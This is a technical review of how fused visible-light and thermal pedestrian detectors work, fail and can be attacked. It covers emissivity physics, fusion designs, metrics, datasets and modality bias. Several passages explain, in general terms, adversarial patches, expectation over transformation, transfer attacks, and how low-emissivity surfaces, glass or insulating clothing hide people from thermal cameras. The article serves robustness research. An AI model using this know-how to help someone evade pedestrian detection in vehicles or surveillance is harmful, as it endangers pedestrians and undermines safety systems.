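# Visible-light and thermal sensing in pedestrian detection: how fused detectors fail and can be attacked

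## How the two cameras see a person and how detectors combine them

Pedestrian detection means finding every person in an image and marking each one with a box. Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars and surveillance cameras depend on it. Most detectors use an ordinary colour camera, which needs light. Researchers have therefore built detectors that also use an image from a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that people and objects give off. A detector that uses both images to produce one set of detections is called a fused detector, also called a multispectral, visible-thermal or RGB-T detector. Each kind of image is called a modality.

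Designers added thermal cameras to pedestrian detectors to handle darkness and bad weather, not for security. But the second camera might also make evasion harder, because the two cameras rely on different physics and a trick that fools one should not affect the other. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* that the security of these detectors has received little attention because people commonly assume that multimodal detectors are fairly robust. Whether this assumption holds depends on what each camera measures and how the detector combines the two measurements.

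### Reflected light and emitted radiation

A visible-light camera records reflected light. A thermal camera works without a lamp because it records infrared radiation that the scene itself emits (Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues, 2014, *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*).

Everything above absolute zero radiates. For an ideal emitter, the wavelength of strongest radiation in metres is about 0.0029 divided by the temperature in kelvin (Wien's law). The sun's surface, near 5,800 K, peaks at about 0.5 micrometres, in the middle of the visible range. Clothing at 30 °C (303 K) peaks at about 9.6 micrometres, almost twenty times longer. At that temperature a person emits practically no visible light, so a colour camera needs the sun, a street lamp or headlights to illuminate them. A thermal camera working near 10 micrometres can detect the radiation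 the person emits.

Air absorbs almost all radiation between 5 and 7.5 micrometres, so thermal cameras work in the clearer bands on either side. They use roughly 2 to 5 micrometres for very hot objects and 8 to 14 micrometres for objects near ambient temperature. Pedestrian detection relies on the second band, called long-wave infrared (LWIR).

The word "infrared" is ambiguous because it covers both thermal imaging and near-infrared night vision, which are different technologies. Near-infrared light lies just beyond red, and a person at body temperature emits practically none of it. A near-infrared camera therefore needs a light source in the dark, as a colour camera does, but people cannot see the light it uses. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) describes the usual light source for outward-facing car cameras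 as LEDs or small lasers at 850 to 940 nanometres, which flash in step with the camera's shutter. Near-infrared cameras' dependence on a lamp limits their range. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cites night-time detection ranges for pedestrians of 165 metres with a long-wave thermal camera and 59 metres with an active near-infrared one. The same survey traces thermal night vision in cars back to the Cadillac DeVille of 2000. Because near-infrared cameras record reflected light, an attack on a near-infrared surveillance camera is not evidence about thermal cameras.

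### Apparent temperature

A thermal camera measures incoming radiation rather than measuring temperature directly. Two surfaces at the same temperature can emit very different amounts of radiation because they differ in emissivity, the fraction of ideal thermal radiation that a surface emits at its temperature. An opaque surface reflects the radiation it does not absorb. Since the fraction a surface absorbs equals its emissivity at any given wavelength, an opaque surface of emissivity e reflects a fraction 1 − e of the thermal radiation that falls on it.

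The camera cannot tell the emitted part from the reflected part. Harrap, Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting of thermography parameters in biology*, write the total as a sum of three terms: radiation that the object emits, radiation that it reflects, and radiation from the air in between. Over short distances the air is almost perfectly transparent and its term drops out. What remains is easiest to express as the temperature of an ideal emitter that would look the same to the camera, the apparent temperature:

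T_app⁴ = e · T⁴ + (1 − e) · T_surroundings⁴

The formula uses temperatures in kelvin. For a surface at 30 °C (303.15 K) with surroundings at 10 °C (283.15 K), an emissivity of 0.95 gives an apparent temperature of about 302.2 K, or 29 °C. An emissivity of 0.1 gives about 285.3 K, or 12 °C. The surface's real temperature is the same in both cases, but its contrast against a background that appears at 10 °C falls from 19 degrees to about 2.

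People have high emissivity. Harrap and colleagues put living tissue at about 0.9 or higher, and *Advanced Cooling Textiles*, a review of fabrics that shed body heat, gives 0.98 for the human body. Polished metals are the standard example of low emissivity. An unclothed person therefore makes a clear thermal silhouette on a cool night, while a thermal camera pointed at polished steel mostly records radiation reflected from the surroundings.

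If the surroundings are also at 30 °C, the formula gives an apparent temperature of 30 °C whatever the surface's emissivity, so a warm day can remove a person's thermal contrast even without an attack.

A surface of low emissivity still shows up in the thermal image. Usamentiaga and colleagues give the smallest temperature difference that a typical camera can resolve as 0.02 to 0.05 °C, and a contrast of 2 °C is at least forty times that. But the surface has an unusual brightness for part of a person, and how a detector trained on ordinary warm silhouettes will respond to it cannot be predicted from physics alone.

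The formula is also an approximation. The fourth power comes from adding up radiation over all wavelengths, but a real camera responds only to its own band, and between 8 and 14 micrometres radiation rises somewhat faster with temperature than the fourth power. For temperatures as close together as 10 and 30 °C, the correction is well under a degree. Emissivity is a larger concern because it varies with wavelength. Engineers therefore average it over the sensor's band, so only the long-wave value matters, and how shiny or dark a material looks to the eye is a poor guide to that value.

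### From an image pair to a set of boxes

Before a detector can combine pictures from a car's visible-light and thermal cameras, a person has to be in the same place in both. This agreement in position and time is called alignment, and it is hard to achieve because two cameras cannot occupy the same point. If the cameras are 20 centimetres apart and have a focal length equivalent to 800 pixels, the shift in pixels between their views of an object is 800 × 0.2 divided by its distance in metres. That comes to 8 pixels at 20 metres and 32 pixels at 5 metres, so no single fixed correction works at both distances. Timing errors also misalign the pictures, since a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

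*Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) lists the need to buy several sensors and calibrate them together among the drawbacks of fusion. Image pairs in public datasets can be misaligned, as *Strip-Fusion* (2026) reports for CVC-14, one of the two datasets it uses to test its proposed fused detector, which also uses sequences of frames.

The next step is easiest to follow in an early design from *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Liu, Zhang, Wang and Metaxas, 2016), which adapted Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose object detector, to pedestrians. The image passes through a stack of learned filters. Filters near the input respond to corners and line segments, while deeper ones respond to larger, more meaningful patterns, such as the outline of a body. The outputs are feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the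 image each pattern occurs.

A small network then runs over the feature maps and proposes about 300 candidate boxes that might contain an object. The detector condenses the features inside each box to a 7 × 7 grid, so that distant and near people get descriptions of the same size. It then computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each box. When several boxes cover the same person, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the one with the highest score. Many newer detectors, including the YOLO family, skip the separate proposal stage and predict boxes and scores in one pass.

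Finally, the detector keeps the boxes that score above a threshold and discards the rest. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 and report that the detectors they attacked gave ordinary pedestrians scores above 0.85. The output is the same whether nobody is there or somebody is there with a score of 0.59. An attacker can therefore hide a person by pushing that person's score below the threshold, without making the image look empty.

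### Where the two modalities join

With two images there is a choice about where along this chain to merge them. Zhu and colleagues sort detectors by that point.

Early fusion combines the images at the input, for instance by adding the thermal image as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, and a single network processes the result. In mid fusion, each image passes through its own stack of filters, and the detector joins the two sets of feature maps partway through; everything after the join is shared. In late fusion, two detectors each produce boxes and scores, which are then merged into one list. A system can also run independent detectors side by side, one per modality, with no learned network combining their outputs. It still needs a rule for cases where only one detector reports a person, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

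Liu, Zhang and colleagues built four fused detectors and compared them on KAIST, a street-scene dataset. Halfway Fusion joins the feature maps after the fourth group of filters, then uses a small mixing layer to form weighted sums of colour and thermal features at each position. In Score Fusion, each single-camera detector passes its boxes to the other for a second score, and the two scores count equally. Single-camera detectors missed about 48 per cent of pedestrians overall, fused ones missed around 40 per cent, and Halfway Fusion did best at 37 per cent. The researchers guessed that this was because features from the middle of the network still hold fine visual detail and already carry some meaning. The figures are a decade old and modern detectors do far better, but the comparison illustrates fairly well why designers like to merge features.

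A claim that "late fusion is more robust" can mean different things in different papers, because papers name the fusion stages differently. Liu and co-authors use Early Fusion for joining features after the first filters, and Late Fusion for joining the features of the last layers before the decision. Judged by where the merging happens, both are forms of mid fusion, and only Score Fusion is late. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless list a detector from the 2016 paper under early fusion.

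With late fusion or independent detectors, the thermal side produces its own result, which an attacker cannot affect before the merge by changing the visible-light image. Early and mid fusion produce no separate thermal result. Their shared layers learn in training how much weight to give each modality, and they may not learn to treat a strong thermal silhouette as sufficient. The detector can therefore rely almost entirely on one image even when both show the person clearly.

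### Measuring detection, and measuring an attack

Scoring a pedestrian detector starts with deciding whether each predicted box is correct. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000 together, so the IoU is 0.6, which meets the common requirement of 0.5. If the shift is 20 pixels, they share 2,000 and cover 6,000, so the IoU drops to 0.33 and the person counts as missed. A 20-pixel alignment error between the cameras would therefore be enough to turn a correct thermal detection into a miss in the visible-light frame.

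Now take a tiny test with four people, in which a detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence:

| Confidence | Matches a person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people the detector finds. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector finds three of the four people and raises one false alarm. Its miss rate, the share of people it fails to find, is 25 per cent.

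A miss rate alone is easy to manipulate, because lowering the detection threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms. Pedestrian researchers therefore usually report a log-average miss rate, which averages over a range of false-alarm levels. They also tend to leave out the hardest cases. The "Reasonable" setting that *Strip-Fusion* describes includes only people who are taller than 55 pixels and at most partly hidden, so a good result there is little evidence of how well a detector finds somebody far away or behind a parked van.

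Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. In the example, precision is 1 for the first half of the recall scale and 0.75 for the next quarter. The last quarter adds nothing because the detector never finds the fourth person, so the AP is 0.69. With several classes of object, researchers average the APs and call the result mAP, but they differ in the IoU they require. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) computes mAP at an IoU of 0.5, while *IRDFusion* (2025) averages over ten requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. The box with an IoU of 0.6 would fail seven of those ten.

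Attack papers tend to report the attack success rate (ASR), which Zhu and colleagues define as the number of target pedestrians left undetected divided by the number of target pedestrians. This counts every missed target, whether or not the attack caused the miss. Suppose the four people in the earlier example all carry a pattern meant to hide them, but it works on only one, whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Two of the four are now below the threshold, so the ASR is 50 per cent, although the detector was already missing one of them without the pattern. AP falls only from 0.69 to about 0.6, because the box with a score of 0.55 still counts towards the curve. One lowered score therefore gives an ASR of 50 per cent, a 25-point rise in the miss rate, and a drop of less than 0.1 in AP.

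This is why a control matters. When Zhu and colleagues filmed volunteers in ordinary clothes, their detectors missed between 9.4 and 19.6 per cent of them, depending on the detector. With an ASR of 30 per cent under the same conditions, perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points would be due to the attack. In their digital tests, the control miss rate was 0.4 per cent or lower, so the raw ASR can be treated as the attack's effect.

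### How an attack works

An adversarial attack is a change to the input optimised to produce a wrong output. For a fused detector, Zhu and colleagues write the goal as f(x_vis, x_thm) < q, where f is the detector's confidence in the person, x_vis and x_thm are the altered visible-light and thermal images, and q is the threshold. A single-modality attack alters only one of the images, and a joint attack alters both. A digital attack edits the image data in software, and a physical attack changes the scene the cameras record.

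How the attacker searches for the change depends on what they know about the detector. In a white-box attack, they have its internals, including its learned weights, and can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the score. They adjust the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat the calculation, often many hundreds of times. In a black-box attack, the internals are hidden, so the attacker either queries the detector and learns from its outputs, or prepares the attack on a detector they do have and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a detector whose internals they haven't seen. Zhu and colleagues used transfer, optimising against one group of detectors and testing on others. Black-box results matter more for security in practice, because few attackers can expect to have a copy of the network inside a particular car.

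A digital attack can spread tiny changes over the whole image. A physical attacker can't alter the whole scene, so physical attacks usually make a strong change to one region, called an adversarial patch. The patch may be a printed sheet, a sticker or a stretch of clothing. Its pattern is generated by optimisation and often doesn't resemble any recognisable object.

Patches designed on a single photograph tend to be brittle. The person turns a little, or a cloud passes, and the pixels that reach the detector are no longer the ones the attacker optimised. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Zhu and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye and co-authors. The attacker stops minimising the score in one view and minimises its average over many random changes of angle, distance and lighting:

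minimise over p: E_t [ f(t(p)) ]

Here p is the pattern, t is a randomly drawn change, and E_t is the average over such draws. Suppose one pattern lowers the score to 0.1 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 from three other angles, for an average of 0.7. A second pattern gives 0.5 from all four angles, so it averages 0.5 and stays under a threshold of 0.6 at every angle. Expectation over transformation favors the second because its average is lower. The method protects only against variation the attacker included, and only as well as the simulation imitates it. A pattern that works at every simulated angle can still fail in the folds of a real coat.

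Using two cameras complicates the search for an attack pattern because both view the same person from nearly the same place at the same moment, so the simulated changes to the two images have to agree. A printed pattern is also physically limited. Ink alters how cloth reflects light between 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres but has little effect on what the cloth radiates near 10 micrometres. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that patterns designed for one modality do not show up effectively in the other. The best-supported argument for fusion as a protection is that an ordinary printed patch leaves the thermal image almost unchanged, though this helps only if the detector uses that image.

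### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use five collections of paired images. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* gives the sizes of FLIR-aligned, LLVIP and M3FD, *YOLOv11-RGBT* (2025) lists the labelled classes for several of the collections, and *Bridging the RGB-IR Gap* (2026) describes DroneVehicle.

- KAIST: 95,328 colour and thermal frame pairs from a moving vehicle, by day and by night, with labels for pedestrians only.
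- FLIR-aligned: 5,142 pairs of driving scenes, day and night, with labels for people, cars and bicycles.
- LLVIP: 15,488 pairs of street scenes in low light, with labels for pedestrians only.
- M3FD: 4,200 pairs in varied weather, light and seasons, with six classes that include both people and vehicles.
- DroneVehicle: colour and infrared images from a drone, with labels for vehicles and none for pedestrians.

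Papers that name the same dataset may use different versions or subsets of it. FLIR-aligned was created because the image pairs in the original FLIR dataset did not line up. It has 4,129 pairs for training and 1,013 for testing. KAIST's original labels were noisy enough that many groups now use a corrected version. *YOLOv11-RGBT* trains on 8,956 KAIST pairs and validates on 2,252, a small part of the full 95,328.

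LLVIP's makers drew the boxes around people mainly on the thermal images and copied them to the colour ones. This affects any comparison between the cameras, because a visible-light detector is penalised for missing people whom darkness hides completely from the colour camera. An attack that hides cars from a drone in DroneVehicle may exploit a general weakness of fusion, but it does not show that the same attack would hide a pedestrian from a detector on a car, because a car is rigid, often has a hot engine, and looks nothing like a pedestrian from above.

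## Failures observed without an attacker

Colour and thermal cameras both miss people in everyday conditions, mostly for different reasons. A colour camera depends on the light from a person differing from the light from the background. In darkness, the sensor collects so little light that random noise is about as large as the difference between a coat and a wall, and a longer exposure blurs anyone who moves. In glare, the sun or a headlight saturates part of the sensor, and detail there disappears because saturated pixels all hold the same maximum value. *Revisiting Modality Imbalance in Multimodal Pedestrian Detection* (Das, Das and colleagues, 2023) lists low light, glare, dense shadow and lenses soiled by mud, sand or snow among the known causes of failure in car cameras.

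Shadows cause trouble even on a bright day, because a camera exposed for a sunlit street leaves a shaded doorway nearly black. Even in perfect light, a person in a grey coat can have too little contrast against a grey wall. At night, the few bright things in the image are often not pedestrians. *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality* (Bie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a night scene in which a network's colour features respond to streetlights and reflective pavement rather than to the pedestrians.

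### How a thermal camera loses a person

A thermal camera can only distinguish a pedestrian from the background if their apparent temperatures differ. Sunlight can warm a road or wall to the temperature of clothing, which makes the silhouette fade. If the wall gets hotter still, the person appears as a dark shape on a bright background. Distance makes a weak contrast worse. Das and colleagues give an example from KAIST in which a faraway pedestrian is recognisable in the colour image but has too little heat contrast to stand out in the thermal one.

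A thermal camera records heat from the outer surface of a person's clothing, and the better the clothing insulates, the closer that surface stays to air temperature. Bie and colleagues, who collected 8,281 sets of matching colour, near-infrared and thermal images across winter, spring and summer, note that heavy winter clothing weakens the thermal signal from the upper body. The detector then has only part of the usual silhouette. Firefighters' protective gear can hide nearly the whole silhouette.

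Window glass lets visible light through but is practically opaque at wavelengths between 8 and 14 micrometres. A thermal camera pointed at a shop window records the temperature of the pane and reflections from the street, and a person standing behind the glass doesn't appear in the image. For the same reason, a thermal camera can't work behind an ordinary windscreen, so carmakers have to mount it outside, where dirt reaches the lens.

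Thermal images also contain less detail. They show an outline and some variation in warmth, but not the hair, skin tone or patterned clothing that help a detector confirm that an upright shape is a person. *MSCoTDet* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors often mistake trees and fire hydrants for pedestrians because their thermal signatures look similar. Thermal sensors also usually have fewer pixels than colour sensors. At a focal length of 800 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is 34 pixels high. On a sensor with the same field of view but half as many pixels in each dimension, the same person is 17 pixels high.

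Readings from most uncooled thermal cameras, the affordable type, drift as the sensor's temperature changes. To recalibrate, these cameras close a small shutter and measure its even surface, which freezes the picture, typically for a fraction of a second. If the freeze lasts half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres without a new thermal image. Benchmarks built from selected image pairs do not measure the effect of that gap.

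### Conditions that weaken both cameras

Some conditions degrade both images at once. Thick fog scatters thermal radiation as well as visible light, because many of its droplets are at least as large as thermal wavelengths. Unrelated problems can also coincide. For example, a person behind glass at night is dark in the visible image and absent from the thermal image.

Distance and obstruction are the best-measured problems that colour and thermal detectors share. *Strip-Fusion* includes KAIST results for two single-camera detectors, one colour and one thermal, both based on the general-purpose detector YOLOv5. For unobstructed people under 45 pixels tall, the log-average miss rate was 74 per cent with colour images and 67 per cent with thermal images. For people over 115 pixels tall, the rates were 0 and 2 per cent. For heavily obstructed people, they were 64 and 66 per cent.

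Fusion helps detect both distant and heavily obstructed people, but fused detectors still miss many of them. The best fused detector in the comparison missed 32 per cent of the distant people, and the best for heavy obstruction, *Strip-Fusion* itself, missed 41 per cent. A parked van blocks both light and heat, so a second camera beside the first adds little information about a person behind it.

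### Complementary errors, by day and by night

The early evidence that the two cameras make different mistakes comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who trained one detector on colour images and another on thermal images before building their fused designs. They counted who found whom among 2,757 people in the KAIST test images:

| | People | Found by both | Colour only | Thermal only | Found by neither |
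|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,003 | 720 | 346 | 176 | 761 |
| Night | 754 | 204 | 44 | 221 | 285 |
| Total | 2,757 | 924 | 390 | 397 | 1,046 |

The colour and thermal detectors each found about 48 per cent of the people, and together they found 62 per cent. Colour did better by day and thermal did better at night, but at all hours each found people the other missed. The researchers attribute some of the daytime differences to people standing in shadow, who are hard to see in colour, and to the effect of sunlight on thermal images.

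The two detectors are only partly complementary. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same person about 27 per cent of the time (0.52 × 0.52), but the actual share was 38 per cent. Their misses tend to coincide, presumably because small and obstructed people are hard for both to detect.

False alarms overlapped much less, with the two detectors sharing only 345 of 2,672. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore considered a hypothetical system that kept every correct detection from either camera and only the shared false alarms. No real system can do this, because there is no way to identify the correct boxes in advance. Accepting a box from either detector keeps the people that only one of them found, but also keeps every false alarm from both. Requiring both detectors to agree removes most false alarms but loses 787 of the 1,711 people found.

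Detectors have improved much since then, but the pattern between day and night remains. The table below gives log-average miss rates in per cent. The KAIST rows come from *Strip-Fusion*, published in January 2026, and the FLIR rows from *MSCoTDet*, which used Co-DETR, a newer single-camera detector.

| Dataset | Detector | Images used | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | YOLOv5 | colour | 19.0 | 30.8 |
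| KAIST | YOLOv5 | thermal | 24.8 | 15.7 |
| KAIST | *Strip-Fusion*, one frame | both | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| KAIST | MS-DETR | both | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| FLIR | Co-DETR | colour | 23.2 | 33.2 |
| FLIR | Co-DETR | thermal | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| FLIR | Co-DETR, late fusion | both | 17.3 | 11.7 |

The FLIR rows show the effect of fusion more clearly than the KAIST rows, because the late-fusion system only merges the outputs of the two single-camera detectors listed above it. On KAIST the fused detectors also differ from YOLOv5 in design, so some of their lead may not come from the second camera. On FLIR the thermal detector was slightly better than the colour detector even by day, so colour detectors aren't always better in daylight.

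Every fused detector in the table did better at night than by day, although the colour image is worse at night. Cooler backgrounds may make thermal silhouettes clearer at night, which would also explain why the thermal-only detectors improve. Another possible explanation is that the fused detectors depend mostly on the thermal image. These datasets can't separate the two explanations, because a thermal camera can usually record a pedestrian at any hour.

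Benchmarks don't measure how hard it is to evade a detector on purpose. A night-time miss rate of 4 per cent is an average over people who weren't trying to hide, in conditions that nobody chose in order to defeat the detector. An attacker can look for the conditions that led to those misses and reproduce them. Finding out whether a miss in one frame would keep a car from braking in time requires tests with vehicles.

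### Modality bias

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, tested directly whether fused detectors depend too much on heat, starting with the training data. The KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR datasets consist of daytime pairs, in which both cameras generally record the pedestrian, and night pairs, in which the thermal camera does so more reliably. They found no images in the three datasets of people visible in colour but hidden in thermal by glass or insulating clothing. Because practically every person in such data has a thermal silhouette, a detector can score well in training by treating the absence of heat as proof that nobody is there.

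Their classification is crude because it counts every night image as one in which colour fails, although the 2016 colour detector found 248 of the 754 people at night, including 44 whom the thermal detector missed. But they are right that a detector trained on these sets learns from hardly any examples of clearly visible people with no thermal silhouette.

The researchers built a test set called ROTX-MP to measure the consequences. In the name, "RO" means that people are visible in RGB, and "TX" means that they are not visible in thermal. The set has 1,000 aligned RGB-thermal image pairs of eight volunteers, filmed from a tripod at up to 15 metres, on streets and indoors. In 737 pairs, the people are behind window glass. In the other 263, which include 150 firefighter scenes, people in heat-insulating clothing stand near people whom both cameras record normally. ROTX-MP is for testing only,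 so no detector trained on it.

The researchers tested four existing fused detectors and their own. The scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Detector | Trained on KAIST | Trained on CVC-14 | Trained on FLIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion | 37.0 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Cross-modality Fusion Transformer | 3.6 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| MBNet | 18.9 | – | – |
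| Uncertainty-guided detector | 21.7 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| Causal Mode Multiplexer | 70.4 | 35.0 | 57.1 |

On the ordinary FLIR test images, the FLIR-trained versions of Halfway Fusion, the transformer and the uncertainty-guided detector had scored between 76 and 85. MBNet failed even though Zhou, Chen and Cao (2020), in *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems*, designed it to balance the two cameras. It estimates from the colour image whether the scene is bright or dark and weights the modalities accordingly, but one weighting for the whole scene can't account for one person behind a window.

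Low scores on a new dataset don't prove bias by themselves, because any detector may do worse in unfamiliar scenes. *MSCoTDet*, by some of the same researchers, adds the missing control, a colour-only detector trained on FLIR. It scored 76 on FLIR and 54 on ROTX-MP, so the unfamiliar scenes lowered its score by about 22 points. The uncertainty-guided fused detector fell from 85 to 12. A thermal-only detector scored 19 on ROTX-MP, which is possible partly because some of the people are not hidden. Three fused detectors in the table, trained on the same data, scored even lower, although they also had a colour image in which the people were plainly visible.

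The detectors being compared differ in design, so the exact gaps between them mean little. Still, a detector that uses both images should not lose to one without a colour camera on a test where colour holds most of the evidence. Modality bias is the most plausible explanation for this result.

The problem also varies a lot between detectors. Kim, Chung and colleagues tested two newer mid-fusion designs. When trained on FLIR, ICAFusion scored 45 and MS-DETR 55, about the same as the colour-only detector. When trained on CVC-14, ICAFusion fell to 28 and MS-DETR to 15. A good result with one training set is therefore weak evidence that a design avoids the problem.

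### How the Causal Mode Multiplexer works

Kim, Shin and colleagues wanted to remove the bias without adding examples of thermally hidden people to the training data. Their detector has a main classifier that uses the fused features of each candidate box, plus a classifier for the colour features alone and another for the thermal features alone. For each possible label, "person" or "background", it combines the three outputs:

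score = log(s_fused × s_colour × s_thermal)

If the colour and thermal classifiers predict the same label, the detector uses this score. If they disagree, it calculates a second score, keeping the real thermal features but replacing the colour and fused features with neutral ones, and subtracts it from the first. The second score estimates what the detector's output would be from the thermal image alone. The researchers call the first score the total effect of the images, the second the direct effect of the thermal image, and the difference the total indirect effect.

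Suppose a firefighter is clear in the colour image but absent from the thermal one. The fused, colour and thermal outputs are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1 for "person", and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9 for "background". Their products are 0.027 for "person" and 0.063 for "background", so the detector misses the firefighter. If a neutral value of 0.5 replaces the fused and colour outputs, the thermal output alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 for "person" and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 for "background". Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so removing this thermal-only effect leaves 0.027 / 0.025 = 1.08 for "person" and 0.063 / 0.225 = 0.28 for "background", which changes the prediction to "person".

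In this example the direct thermal vote cancels out completely, so the decision depends on the colour and fused outputs. The detector applies the same rule during training. The two single-camera classifiers often disagree on night-time image pairs, so the fused classifier has to learn to recognise the person without the direct thermal vote.

The switch between the two scores was important. With KAIST training, the full method scored 70 on ROTX-MP and had a miss rate of 8.5 per cent on ordinary KAIST images, compared with 8.7 per cent for the original detector. Subtracting the thermal effect in every case lowered the ROTX-MP score to 56 and raised the miss rate to 12.1 per cent. Subtracting it only at test time gave a score of 57 and a miss rate of 27.3 per cent.

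There were smaller costs within those averages. The night miss rate on KAIST rose from 5.1 to 5.9 per cent, and the daytime rate on CVC-14 rose from 23.9 to 27.8, although CVC-14 improved overall. (*Strip-Fusion* lists 8.54 per cent for the method's night result on KAIST, which is the overall figure in the original paper and looks like a copying error.)

The remedy was not designed for attacks, and its rule could be a drawback under one. Suppose a printed pattern suppresses the colour classifier's output in daylight while the thermal silhouette stays clear. The two classifiers' outputs then differ, just as they do at night, and the detector discounts the thermal classifier's own output, which was correct. The fused classifier may still find the person. Kim, Shin and colleagues tested no adversarial patterns, so the size of this risk is unknown.

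### Keeping the two decisions separate

A simpler way to avoid the bias is to detect people separately in each camera's image. The late-fusion system in *MSCoTDet* runs a colour detector and a thermal detector independently, and where their boxes overlap it takes the higher of the two confidence scores. It scored 59 on ROTX-MP when trained on FLIR, about 2 points above the Causal Mode Multiplexer, and 45 when trained on CVC-14, almost 10 points above. These results show that a system can do fairly well on thermally hidden people without any special correction, provided that a missing thermal silhouette can't override the colour result. They don't show that late fusion is the better remedy, because the system also uses newer and stronger detectors.

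A detector labelled "late fusion" can still perform poorly. ProbEn, which merges finished detections using probability theory, scored only 17 in the FLIR comparison. The version Kim, Chung and colleagues tested merged the outputs of an early-fusion detector, a mid-fusion detector and a thermal-only detector. None of the three used colour alone, so all of them could carry the thermal bias.

*MSCoTDet* adds language models to its late-fusion system. GPT-4V, a multimodal model, describes the contents of each candidate box, once for the colour image and once for the thermal image. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 50 examples, then scores each description separately, followed by the two together. When a figure appears in the colour image but not in the thermal one, this last step can attribute the difference to heat-insulating clothing. The system averages the resulting score with the one from the ordinary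 detectors.

This raised the ROTX-MP score from 59 to 67 with FLIR training and from 45 to 58 with CVC-14 training. The researchers report that the pipeline takes 0.20 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 without the language models, which seems remarkably fast given that it queries two hosted models.

Adding language models to mid-fusion detectors usually made them worse. With FLIR training, MS-DETR's score dropped from 55 to 30 and the Causal Mode Multiplexer's from 57 to 37. The language models describe only the boxes that a detector proposes, and a mid-fusion detector proposes one set of boxes for both images. If its thermal bias leaves a person without a box, the language models can't describe that person.

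*MSCoTDet*'s comparison table lists the earlier paper's scores for KAIST training under FLIR training for Halfway Fusion, the transformer and the uncertainty-guided detector, so the figures above for those three come from the earlier paper.

### Misalignment

Even an unbiased detector can fail to combine two good images if the person is in a different place in each. Warping one image to match the other leaves a shift at every distance but one, which *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on thermal imaging of cultural heritage, gives as

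shift = f · b · (1/z − 1/z₀)

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras, z is the distance to the object, and z₀ is the distance at which the images match. With cameras only 6.5 centimetres apart and a focal length of 2,137 pixels, the shift varies by about 40 pixels between objects at 3 and 20 metres.

For detection, what matters is the shift relative to the person's size. A person W metres wide covers f · W / z pixels, so the shift as a fraction of that width is

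r = (b / W) · |1 − z/z₀|

and two boxes of equal size, shifted sideways by that fraction, have an IoU of (1 − r) / (1 + r). Take cameras 20 centimetres apart, images matched at 20 metres, and a person half a metre wide. At 10 metres r is 0.2 and the IoU is 0.67. At 40 metres r is 0.4 and the IoU is 0.43, too low to count as a match at the usual requirement of 0.5. The shift is 8 pixels at 10 metres and only 4 at 40 metres, but the distant person is so narrow that the smaller shift does more harm.

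A delay between the visible and thermal images also misaligns them. A pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, more than a quarter of their width. If the car carrying the cameras turns at 20 degrees per second, the same delay shifts the whole scene by about 28 pixels at a focal length of 800 pixels, which is more than the width of a person 20 metres away.

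When the two images are misaligned, a mid-fusion network combines a person's colour with the temperature of the wall next to them in the features at one position. Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes the two cameras contribute unevenly. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) reports that shifts remain even after alignment software has processed the images, and that they severely degrade detection, especially of tiny objects seen from drones.

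Results on CVC-14, whose image pairs are often badly misaligned, give some idea of how misalignment affects detection. The thermal-only YOLOv5 detector in *Strip-Fusion* missed 22 per cent of pedestrians on KAIST and 81 per cent on CVC-14. The CVC-14 test used labels from the visible-light images alone, so it probably counted many correct thermal detections as misses because their boxes did not line up with the labels. Other differences must contribute, since the newer thermal-only detector in *MSCoTDet* missed 36 per cent on CVC-14. The fused detectors in *Strip-Fusion*'s comparison missed 16 to 22 per cent on CVC-14, against 6 to 10 per cent on KAIST.

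Shifting one image in a pair by a known amount while keeping everything else the same gives a cleaner measurement of how misalignment affects detection. *Efficient RGB-T Object Detection via Sparse Cross-Modality Fusion* (2026) did this with two detectors, one that fuses features across the whole image and one that fuses them only in promising regions. Misalignment impaired both, but adding shifted pairs to the training data substantially reduced the damage to the region-based detector.

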